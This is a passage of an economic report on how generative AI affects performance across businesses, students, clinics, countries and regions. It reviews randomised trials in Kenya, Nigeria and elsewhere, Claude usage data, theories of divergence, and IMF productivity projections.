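The adviser had no detectable average effect on either outcome. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it, while owners who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If a strong business earned 300 and a weak one 100, those changes would take them to 345 and 90, raising the ratio between them from 3 to 3.8.

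The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser's effects on strong and weak businesses differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread around their average. This difference is small to detect with 640 businesses. If half of them counted as strong, and half of each group had the adviser, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Adjusting for each business's earlier revenue can reduce this noise, but the exact size of the difference remains uncertain. The tendency of weak businesses to recover and strong ones to slip back can't explain the result, because it would happen with or without the adviser.

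The owners in both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they acted on. In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same researchers wrote that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. The World Bank's explanation, that stronger owners used the chatbot in ways that drew out more tailored advice, does not fit the published finding that questions and advice were similar.

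### Tutoring in Nigeria and elsewhere

Results for students are more encouraging. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which first-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. Using a chatbot would naturally improve AI knowledge and digital skills, but the students also gained 0.23 standard deviations in English alone, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

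The students also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their third-term examination, so the gain was not limited to the researchers' own test. San Martin and Sajid (2025) re-ran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every exhibit. This confirms the calculations but does not show that another trial would get the same result. The programme also gave students extra time on English, so any well-run after-school class might have produced some of the gain.

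The World Bank has combined the Nigerian results with those of five other experiments on AI tutoring, for 17 estimates in all. The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations for about 30 sessions.

| Country | What the estimates cover | Effect, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Mathematics | +0.36 |
| Nigeria | Whole test; third-term examination | +0.31; +0.21 |
| United States | Ten estimates for reading, vocabulary and mathematics | −0.01 to +0.55, average about +0.14 |
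| China | Word learning; story comprehension | +0.19; −0.06 |
| Türkiye | Chatbot with safeguards; ordinary chatbot | −0.05; −0.09 |

The gains in Ghana and Nigeria were about twice the American average. This is consistent with tutoring software helping most where good teaching is scarce, but the American students used different and older tools. Six of the ten American estimates come from a programme that alternated human tutors with a computer-based learning platform in school years before 2020, before ChatGPT existed. There are also few studies, and the World Bank warns that early published results may overstate the typical effect.

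The World Bank equates 0.12 standard deviations with at least half a year of schooling, reasoning that students in low- and middle-income countries need 4.7 years or more of schooling to advance one standard deviation. That conversion is generous, because most of the estimates behind the 0.12 come from the United States. It also makes any gain look large where students learn little in a normal year.

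The Turkish experiment shows why results can mislead when students are measured while they still have the tool. Both chatbots improved performance during practice. Once the researchers took them away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had one. Safeguards against copying answers removed most of that harm.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship instead of a doctor's degree. Its software, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert.

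*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. Penda had chosen by lottery which clinicians in each of 15 clinics got the tool, and 57 with it and 49 without it took part. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, which left a lot of room for improvement.

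Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

A second trial at Penda, published in 2026, directly assessed patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

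The raw comparison is slightly misleading because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. With about a hundred failures in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of more than a third.

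Clinicians with AI wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI, as were the odds for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

One possible reason is that 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure anyway, which left little to improve. Another is that AI improves the written record more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor independently examined each patient and rated the original and revised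 plans in random order, without knowing which was which. Only the doctor's plan affected treatment, to protect patients.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for urinary infections and anaemia, and it did not help them find more cases.

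In the first Penda study, doctors identified errors by reading the notes, so the fall in errors may overstate the benefit to patients. However, Penda had refined its software with its own clinicians for months, while the Kano tool was a prototype.

Some medical tools require less judgement from the user. AI that detects diabetic eye damage in photographs increased the number of patients screened per day by 39.5% in clinics in Bangladesh. In Rwanda, it increased the rate at which patients followed up on referrals by 30.1%, compared with waiting for a person to read the images. Such results are still rare. The World Bank cites a review of nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 of them measured the causal effects that tools for frontline staff in poorer settings had on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

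### The levelling argument

Early workplace studies suggested that AI reduces differences in productivity between workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents using an AI assistant that suggested replies. Output rose by 15% on average, with less skilled agents gaining most and the best agents gaining little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' habits to newer ones. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so the study also provides some evidence from a lower-income country, though from an unusually well-equipped workplace.

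In another study in the World Bank's summary, an AI navigation system narrowed the productivity gap between more and less skilled taxi drivers by 14%. Not all the other studies measured differences by skill, but they found large average gains on office work. Workers randomly given AI spent 40% less time on simple writing tasks and 56% less on a programming task. In 66 large companies, people given Microsoft's Copilot spent 12% less time on email. The Copilot figure is probably closer to the effect in an ordinary working day, when people also attend meetings and wait for colleagues.

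The levelling argument extends these findings to countries. If AI helps less skilled people most, and poorer countries have more untrained people and fewer experts to consult, the average gain per user should be larger there. A village health worker with an AI adviser would perform more like a doctor, and a new shopkeeper more like an experienced one.

In the customer-support study, the "less skilled" agents were less skilled than others at the same company, but all of them could use a computer and had passed the company's hiring process. A weak agent at a call centre may have more schooling than most workers in the country. AI could therefore narrow the gap between colleagues and still do little for people who cannot get such a job.

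The Kano trial comes closer to testing whether the argument holds between professions. Community health workers there have a three-year diploma, and their plans fell well short of the doctors'. AI did not make their plans more like the doctors'. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap. So the health workers probably missed things during the examination, and the advice was not good enough to replace a doctor even with better information.

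### Why the results differ

Customer-support agents and Kenyan business owners used AI for very different kinds of work. Customers at one company tend to have the same problems, the company has many of the right answers, and an agent soon sees whether a reply has worked. Whether a shopkeeper should cut prices or take out a loan depends on facts that a chatbot doesn't have, such as what the shop next door charges, and the owner may not learn for months whether the decision was right. The value of such advice depends heavily on the user's ability to reject the bad parts.

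This explanation fits the Kenyan finding that owners differed mainly in which advice they acted on, but others are possible. Struggling owners may have had less money to carry out advice properly, or been less able to recover from a mistake. The two studies also used different tools in different countries and measured different outcomes, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A better test would give the same people an AI tool for both routine and open-ended tasks.

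The clinical trials also suggest that users' judgement matters. In Kano, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's decisions as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

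Most of the advice at Penda was good, and clinicians would have done better to follow it than to ignore it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the second trial and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases.

Training and encouragement can help users gain more from AI. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left serious alerts unresolved nearly as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. In an experiment with start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, information about how other firms had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44% and almost doubled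 revenues. These cases suggest people can learn some of what strong users know. If so, the gap in gains will depend partly on who gets training, which large companies in rich countries are more likely to provide.

### Prompts and practice among Claude users

Anthropic's records cover far more users than any trial, but access was not randomly assigned. Appel and colleagues found that the schooling needed to understand people's prompts correlated with the schooling needed to understand Claude's replies at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across American states. They took this as a sign that people get more from Claude if they can write more sophisticated prompts.

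The correlation between the schooling needed for prompts and for replies would be this high even if prompts had no effect on how useful the answers were. A question about contract law needs a more complicated answer than one about dinner, whoever asks it. In the same data, prompts and replies about software both needed 13.8 years of schooling, while prompts about managing everyday life needed 9.1 years and replies needed 9.4. Countries where more people ask about software would therefore score higher on both measures. The averages also describe only people who already use Claude.

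A simple answer may help a farmer with little schooling more than a longer one full of technical terms. To test whether skill at writing prompts matters, researchers would need to give people with different levels of education the same task and judge the finished work.

Appel and colleagues also estimated that Claude speeds up more complex tasks by a larger factor, ninefold for tasks with high-school-level prompts and twelvefold for those with college-level prompts. On a task that takes an hour without AI, however, a ninefold speedup saves 53 minutes and a twelvefold one saves 55. The time estimates also came from Claude, which was less likely to succeed at college-level tasks (66%) than at the simplest ones (70%). The differences in speedup are therefore weak evidence that better-educated countries gain much more from each use.

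The evidence on practice comes from Anthropic, which found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate four points higher than newer users. The gap was about five points before any adjustment and about three after adjusting only for the task. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and might have rated confident, well-organised users more highly.

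These adjustments do not remove the selection problem. Early users may have been more able from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 70%. If 40 of the less successful people leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average success rate rises from 65% to about 68%, even if each person's own rate stays the same.

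Penda's data come closer to showing that people learn, because Penda recorded the same clinicians' visits over time. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they began to avoid the mistakes it flagged. But Penda was also adjusting the tool during the first month to reduce needless alerts, which may explain part of the fall.

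If practice does make people better at using AI, countries that started early would have an advantage, but it would last only if early users kept improving or new models kept requiring new skills. Otherwise, a country whose users started a year later would catch up about a year later.

### What these trials leave out

Trials measure what happens when researchers or employers give people a tool, often with training and support, but not who would take it up unprompted. An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits. Penda was also unusually well prepared for AI. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an older set of automatic reminders had already raised its clinicians' compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A public clinic with paper records might have more errors to correct, but it could not run this software.

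Most trials also miss effects on people outside them. If a Kenyan shop gained 15% by winning customers from the shop next door, total sales in the town would not have changed. If the second shop were in the comparison group, the trial would also overstate the gain, because the second shop would have lost sales to the first. When many firms adopt the same tool, competition may pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices.

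Wages can change too, because a call centre that can bring new agents up to standard quickly has less reason to pay extra for experience. It may also hire more or fewer people. The customer-support study measured output per agent, and the effect on pay and jobs depends on how many other companies adopt similar tools. Estimating how such individual gains affect national income requires economic theory.

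The trials were also short. The Kenyan business trial lasted five months, the Nigerian tutoring programme lasted six weeks, and the 2026 Penda trial followed each patient for two weeks. Six weeks is long enough to learn some English but too short to find out whether students go on to earn more.

Finally, today's models are much more capable than those tested. The business and tutoring trials used GPT-4, and the first Penda study used GPT-4o because slower models, which reason before answering, would have kept clinicians waiting. Better advice should reduce the harm to people who follow it uncritically, which would make the Kenyan result less likely to recur. Software that carries out a whole task, such as doing a shop's accounts instead of explaining how to do them, could further reduce the need for skill.

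Stronger models could also favour people who are already ahead. An agent that can run much of a business's marketing is worth more to an owner with many customers, good records and the money to pay for it. Basic help is already cheap. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient in the 2026 trial, so even poor clinics could probably afford the model, but the electronic records, internet connection and staff training it relied on cost far more.

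## Economic theory: when productivity gains widen gaps between places

AI widens the relative gap between two places only if it raises income by a larger percentage in the richer one. If the richer place starts with R times the income of the poorer one, and AI raises their incomes by g and h respectively, then

new ratio = R × (1 + g) / (1 + h)

The ratio rises if g is larger than h and falls if h is larger.

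Much of the disagreement about AI and global inequality is over which of the two gains will be larger. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) presents the pessimistic view, and its title recalls the nineteenth century, when industrial countries left the rest of the world behind. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) presents the optimistic view, with the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, urging poorer countries to "seize" the lifeline. The World Bank also warns that gaps could widen if governments do nothing.

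### Adding up the gain from tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats an economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. By a result called Hulten's theorem, a small saving in one part of an economy raises total output by the saving times that part's share of output. Economists who follow this approach estimate the gain roughly as

productivity gain = exposed share of tasks × share of those where AI is used × cost saving × labour share

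The exposed share is the fraction of tasks that AI could do or speed up. The cost saving is the fraction of a task's labour cost that AI saves, net of the cost of the AI. The labour share is the fraction of output that goes to workers. The formula includes it because AI saves workers' time but does not reduce rent or the cost of machinery.

The numbers in this table are invented. The rich country starts with ten times the income of the poor one.

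| Invented case | Exposed | Used | Cost saving | Labour share | Gain | Income ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.25% | |
| Poor country | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 10.20 |
| Poor country with equal take-up | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63% | 10.16 |
| Poor country with equal exposure | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75% | 10.15 |
| Poor country with both | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.88% | 10.04 |

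Because the factors multiply, the poor country gains little from catching up on only one of them. Even with equal take-up, it would match the rich country's 2.25% gain only if AI removed 90% of the labour cost of each task. At its original take-up, even removing the whole labour cost would not be enough. Poorer countries can therefore fall behind if AI is useful for few of their tasks, even if less skilled workers gain most from it, as some trials suggest.

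Real differences in exposure are smaller than in the example, at least for developing countries as a group. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation and could make another 18.7% meaningfully more productive, for a total of 33%. In developing countries the shares are 4.5% and 16.2%, for a total of 21%. Exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT. Low take-up is therefore the larger obstacle for now, and low exposure limits how much poorer countries could gain later. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) adds a third factor, access to data and technology.

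These effects are small. In the example, the ratio would fall from 10.2 back to 10 if the poor country grew two percentage points faster than the rich one for a single year. World Bank economists report larger gains under more optimistic assumptions, with advanced economies gaining more than twice as much as poorer ones. But a large and lasting divergence would probably require something the formula leaves out, such as AI speeding up growth in rich countries year after year or reducing income in poorer ones.

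### Skills, management and practice

A firm that wants more than quick answers from AI often has to reorganise its work, train its staff and put its records in order. Rich countries have more firms that can do this. In the World Bank survey of six developing countries, firms with above-median management practices were 17% more likely to use AI. Well-run firms differ in other ways too, so better management may not be the reason they use AI more.

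Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that a technology can spread widely without helping poorer countries catch up, because using new knowledge productively is a skill in itself. They find that countries have closed gaps in capital and schooling more readily than gaps in productivity. They estimate that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years on average to leave that group if its workforce's skills are below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they are above it. These estimates describe how countries have moved between groups in the past, and countries above the threshold may also have had better institutions, which could explain part of the difference.

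Weak-link models give one reason why new technology can fail to raise output. According to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), economists use them to explain large income differences between countries. In the simplest version, output depends on whichever input is scarcest. If a clinic can diagnose 60 patients a day but has medicine for only 40, software that doubles the number of diagnoses won't let it treat any more patients. If the clinic has medicine for 60 but staff who can diagnose only 40, the same software could let it treat 20 more. Whether AI widens the income gap therefore depends partly on whether poorer countries lack expertise most or are equally short of electricity, medicine and credit.

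Early users may also gain from practice, though the evidence from Claude is ambiguous. The share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% over the eight months to August 2025. Appel and colleagues did not settle whether people had learned to delegate or the models had improved. If the models had improved, latecomers would get the same benefit as soon as they started using the newest version.

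### Research and clustering

AI could have a more lasting effect if it speeds up research. The World Bank calls AI a "metatechnology", one that people can use to develop other technologies. Suppose it raised annual growth in income per person from 2% to 3% in the rich country and left it at 2% in the poor one. After 30 years, the income ratio would rise from 10 to 13.4, a far larger change than in the task example. But this assumes that the poor country cannot use the rich one's discoveries. Ideas have usually spread, though often slowly.

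Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry that ideas will spread less freely with AI than with earlier technologies. Governments in rich countries paid for much of the basic research behind those technologies, and anyone could use the results, but private companies may keep more of their AI research to themselves.

AI companies also tend to gather in the same places. An engineer who moves to San Francisco finds more employers and more people to learn from, and a new company there has more engineers to hire. Each arrival makes the city more attractive to the next, so a small early lead can grow. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that a few "superstar countries" could end up with most of the income from developing AI, much as a few firms dominate other digital markets.

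### Wages, machines and capital

High wages make it more profitable to replace people with machines. A robot that costs $10,000 a year and does one person's job saves money where the wage is $30,000 but not where it is $3,000. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) built a model in which rich countries start with more robots because their wages are higher and they have more of the other equipment that robots need. When robots improve, these countries gain most.

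The higher returns also draw investment out of poorer countries, a pattern economists call "uphill" capital flow. Workers there then have less equipment, and output falls for a time. In a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers, output in countries with many such workers may fall permanently.

Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, reach the milder conclusion that divergence between countries is temporary but could last a long time. In their model, advanced economies adopt AI early and start growing faster at once. Poorer economies adopt it later and at first face a higher cost of capital, which slows their growth.

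This argument applies better to robots than to chatbots, which cost firms little to start using. But companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for the world's savings. Some of that money goes to poorer countries. According to the World Bank, Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients of foreign investment in data centres.

### Profits and fees

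When a Kenyan firm pays an American company for AI, part of the gain from using it becomes American income. Quach and Huang (2026) point out in *AI-as-a-Service* that most economies in ASEAN+3 (the Southeast Asian countries plus China, Japan and South Korea) get the most advanced AI as a service from a few foreign providers.

Fees paid to foreign companies affect the income ratio mainly by reducing the poor country's gain. In the invented example, if these fees take 10 percentage points of the poor country's 25% cost saving, its gain falls from 0.25% to 0.15%. The fees equal 0.1% of its output. If the rich country has the same population, they add only about 0.01% to its income, because its economy is ten times as large.

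Providers can charge more when they face less competition. Korinek and Stiglitz expect little competition because AI is expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a very large market. Companies that collect more data may also train better products, which makes it harder for others to catch up. Open models, which anyone can download, limit what providers can charge, but the World Bank found that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

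Some of the income from building AI goes to low- and middle-income countries, which earned about a third of the export value of AI-enabling goods, such as chips and other electronics, in 2024. The largest exporters among them in 2025 were China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, so these exports help a few middle-income countries far more than the poorest ones.

### Services and goods that poorer countries sell

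A bank might pay $25 an hour for a customer-service agent in Ohio and $5 for one in Manila. If software can do the job for $1 an hour, Manila loses its cost advantage. The outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, and Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports. Such industries can contribute far more to growth than to employment. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology together provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

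Theory does not settle whether AI will shrink these exports. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, model an advanced and an emerging economy whose firms consist of workers, who handle routine problems, and more knowledgeable "solvers", who help when the workers get stuck. Before AI, the advanced economy specialises in solving and the emerging one in routine work. In the model, all the computers that run AI are in the advanced economy.

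If AI agents know only as much as a routine worker, the advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving fall, and the pattern of trade may reverse. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains that firms in the emerging economy can then use agents as extra workers and promote their most capable people to problem-solvers. If agents know as much as problem-solvers, the advanced economy exports more problem-solving. Demand for routine work in the emerging economy also grows, because there are more solvers to support it.

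A country can move into more advanced exports while many of its people lose out. Ide and Talamàs (2024) find in a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, that basic autonomous agents harm the least knowledgeable people. They compete with the agents and get help from less capable humans, because the best solvers switch to supervising AI. More advanced agents benefit both the least and the most knowledgeable. AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

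Much of the trial evidence that AI helps weaker workers the most comes from tools that gave advice, such as the customer-support assistant. Companies now also use agents that complete whole tasks, and those results may not apply to them. But the model treats an agent as a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge, which is a strong assumption for jobs where customers want to talk to a human.

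Korinek and Stiglitz make a broader argument that also covers countries that export raw materials or goods made with cheap labour. Technology can worsen a country's terms of trade, the price of what it sells relative to what it buys. Suppose world output is 100 and countries selling raw materials receive 40 of it. AI then raises output to 110 but lets factories use fewer materials, so the sellers' share falls to 30%, or 33. Their income falls by 17.5% even though world output has grown. The same can happen to countries that mainly supply labour.

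In their model, whether workers' losses last depends on natural resources. AI makes it profitable to build more machines, and a larger stock of machines normally raises wages. But building them uses materials and energy. Workers eventually gain if these are abundant enough for many machines to be built, while wages may stay lower permanently if they are scarce.

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT and thought that job losses might come first in unskilled and routine work. Generative AI has turned out to be most useful for office work, which is more common in rich countries. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged great uncertainty, but argued that even a 10% chance of significant labour-saving innovation would deserve attention.

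Trade can also help poorer countries. If AI makes American software or engineering advice cheaper, countries that buy them gain without using AI themselves.

### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

The main optimistic argument is that AI supplies expertise that poorer countries lack. A chatbot that can answer a legal question saves a little time for someone who already has a lawyer, but may be the only advice available to someone who doesn't. The World Bank gives the example of Nuru, a phone app that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves without an internet connection. It was more accurate than agricultural extension officers, the advisers governments send to farmers.

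The task formula can miss gains like these if economists count only office tasks, or only work that people already do. Suppose that farming is a quarter of the poor country's output and that AI weather forecasts and crop advice raise harvests by 10% on a fifth of its farmland. Output rises by 0.5%, twice the 0.25% gain from office tasks. If the advice reached four-fifths of the farmland, the total gain from farming and office tasks would be 2.25%, the same as in the rich country. In a rich country where farming is 2% of output, the same advice would add at most 0.2%. These numbers are also invented, and 10% is an optimistic guess. In some trials, such as the one with health workers in Nigeria, AI advice changed what people did without clearly improving it.

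AI can also let more people into skilled jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a race between productivity and scarcity. Wages in an occupation tend to rise as each worker produces more, and to fall as AI reduces the expertise needed to enter it. In a country short of accountants, new accountants could raise output even if they lowered the pay of existing ones. But most of these jobs still require a certain level of education, and people in poor countries often have less education.

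### Copying and falling prices

Standard growth theory predicts that poorer countries will catch up, because adopting a technology costs less than inventing it and because a new machine adds more output where machines are scarce. AI seems to fit the first reason well. Training one of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting an existing model to a new language or task costs much less. Developers in Latin America, for example, made Latam-GPT by adapting an open model from the American company Meta.

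The World Bank reports that the price of a given amount of output from a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024. The smallest model with that capability shrank from 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that store what a model has learned) to 3.8 billion. Models with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection.

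Lower AI prices matter most where wages are low. If AI saves an office worker 5% of their time, the time saved is worth $1,500 a year on a salary of $30,000 and $150 on a salary of $3,000. At $240 a year, a common subscription price, only the employer paying the higher salary would buy it. At $50, both would. The price cut would bring AI to new users in the poor country, while in the rich one it would mostly save money for existing users.

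However, the best models keep improving while older ones get cheaper, so poorer countries could have good AI that is still several years behind the best. This lag matters less for a farmer with no adviser than for a software company that competes with American ones.

Poorer countries might not catch up even if AI were free, because they may lack the skills that Imam and Temple emphasise. They think AI could help poorer countries converge if it lowered the cost of learning, adapting and implementing new technology. An AI model can explain how to set up an accounting system or repair a pump, and can help a firm adopt AI. Appel and colleagues credit Korinek with the observation that AI may speed its own spread by working out how it can be used in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. This is plausible, but firms with more skilled staff may also be better at getting such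 help.

### Jobs at risk in rich countries

According to World Bank figures, generative AI could boost about 1.3 jobs for each job it puts at risk in high-income countries, compared with 3.6 in developing countries. Workers in rich countries may therefore lose more.

This could narrow the gap in wages without narrowing the gap in output. If a company replaces a clerk with AI, it still produces the same output, and its owners keep the money that went to the clerk. The task formula assumes that the clerk finds other work of similar value. If a third of the labour that AI freed in the hypothetical rich country stayed idle, the country's gain would fall from 2.25% to 1.5%, which is still six times the poor country's gain. Rich countries also have better unemployment insurance and more money to retrain people, so losing a job may do less harm there.

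### Regions of one country

Most of these arguments also apply to regions. Large cities have more office work, better-managed firms and more AI companies than small towns. For these reasons, the consultancy Oxford Economics, in its briefing *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), expects cities with strong professional services to gain most. But people can move between regions far more easily than between countries, which changes the result.

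If AI raises wages in San Francisco, workers from elsewhere in the United States can move there. Their arrival holds wages down in San Francisco, and employers in the places they left may have to pay more to keep staff. Migration can therefore spread the gain even as output becomes more concentrated in one city.

Migration can also widen the gap in average income between places if mainly well-paid people move. Suppose a region has 100 workers, 20 earning $100,000 and 80 earning $40,000, so the average is $52,000. If ten of the well-paid workers leave, the average falls to about $46,700, although nobody who stayed earns less. The average rises in any city where the newcomers earn more than the existing average.

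House prices determine how many people can move to places with higher wages. In a city that builds few homes, newcomers push up rents, so part of the wage gain goes to landlords. If rents rise 20%, a household that spends 30% of its income on housing and gets a 10% raise is only about 4% better off. A cleaner who spends 40% on housing and gets a 2% raise is about 6% worse off. Low-paid workers therefore have a reason to leave the city or never move there, which leaves them in regions with fewer opportunities. Using a model of local labour markets, Cardullo and Sechi (2026) find in *Hot property. The amplifying effects of housing costs on regional inequality* that housing costs can significantly amplify the effect of local changes on regional inequality.

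Goff's *Cities sell knowledge AI sells it* reports that the median American house price rose from just over 3 times the median income in 1990 to 5.5 times in 2022. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the ratio is more than ten. Goff cites the economists Ganong and Shoag, who argue that high house prices have kept low-income workers out of rich cities and slowed convergence between American regions. Workers without a degree also have less to gain from moving, because the extra pay they could expect in a large city fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015.

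Expensive housing may also affect where AI replaces workers. Employers in expensive cities pay more for the same work, so they save more by automating it. According to an American Economic Association summary of a study by Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, local house prices play an important role in which jobs technology removes, and where. If AI follows this pattern, clerical workers in rich cities could lose their jobs first, which might reduce average wages but would also increase inequality within those cities.

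Some evidence suggests that AI can help less advanced cities. *AI and robotics as drivers of China's urban innovation* (Rodríguez-Pose and You, 2026) finds that AI and robotics increased innovation in 270 Chinese cities between 2009 and 2019, especially in cities at or below the technological frontier. The study period ended before generative AI, and more innovation does not necessarily mean higher incomes.

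Trade also affects regions within a country differently from whole countries. A firm in New York can sell AI-based accounting to a small town without a border, a tariff or another currency in the way, so local accountants have little protection. The town's residents get cheaper services, but some of the income moves to New York. When a country loses exports, its currency may fall, which makes its other goods cheaper abroad. A region that shares a national currency can't adjust this way, but it usually receives money from the national government, since taxes on New York's profits can help pay for pensions and schools elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no comparable system exists between countries, so poorer countries that lose from AI cannot count on compensation from those that gain.

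## Model projections for countries and regions

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Bank have used models of the world economy to estimate how large these effects might be. In most of their projections, AI raises output everywhere but more in rich countries. Relative incomes change by only a few percent over 10 to 15 years, and the differences between countries depend heavily on the economists' numerical assumptions.

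### The IMF's projection

Cerutti and colleagues, at the IMF, started from a benchmark for how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. They then scaled the benchmark up or down for each group of countries:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × readiness) / (benchmark country's exposure × readiness) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose required abilities overlap most with what AI can do. Readiness is a country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI chips, data and services. A model of trade, investment and interest rates then calculates how the productivity gains affect output.

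The benchmark is very uncertain. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the United States, that using it would pay off in 23% of those, and that it would save 27% of their cost. Aghion and Bunel instead used 60%, 50% and 40% for these three figures. Multiplying each set together, and by a labour share of about 57%, gives gains of 0.7% and 6.8% over ten years. Cerutti and colleagues ran their model with two American gains between these, 1.5% and 4.3%.

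| Country group | Readiness | Output gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
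| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

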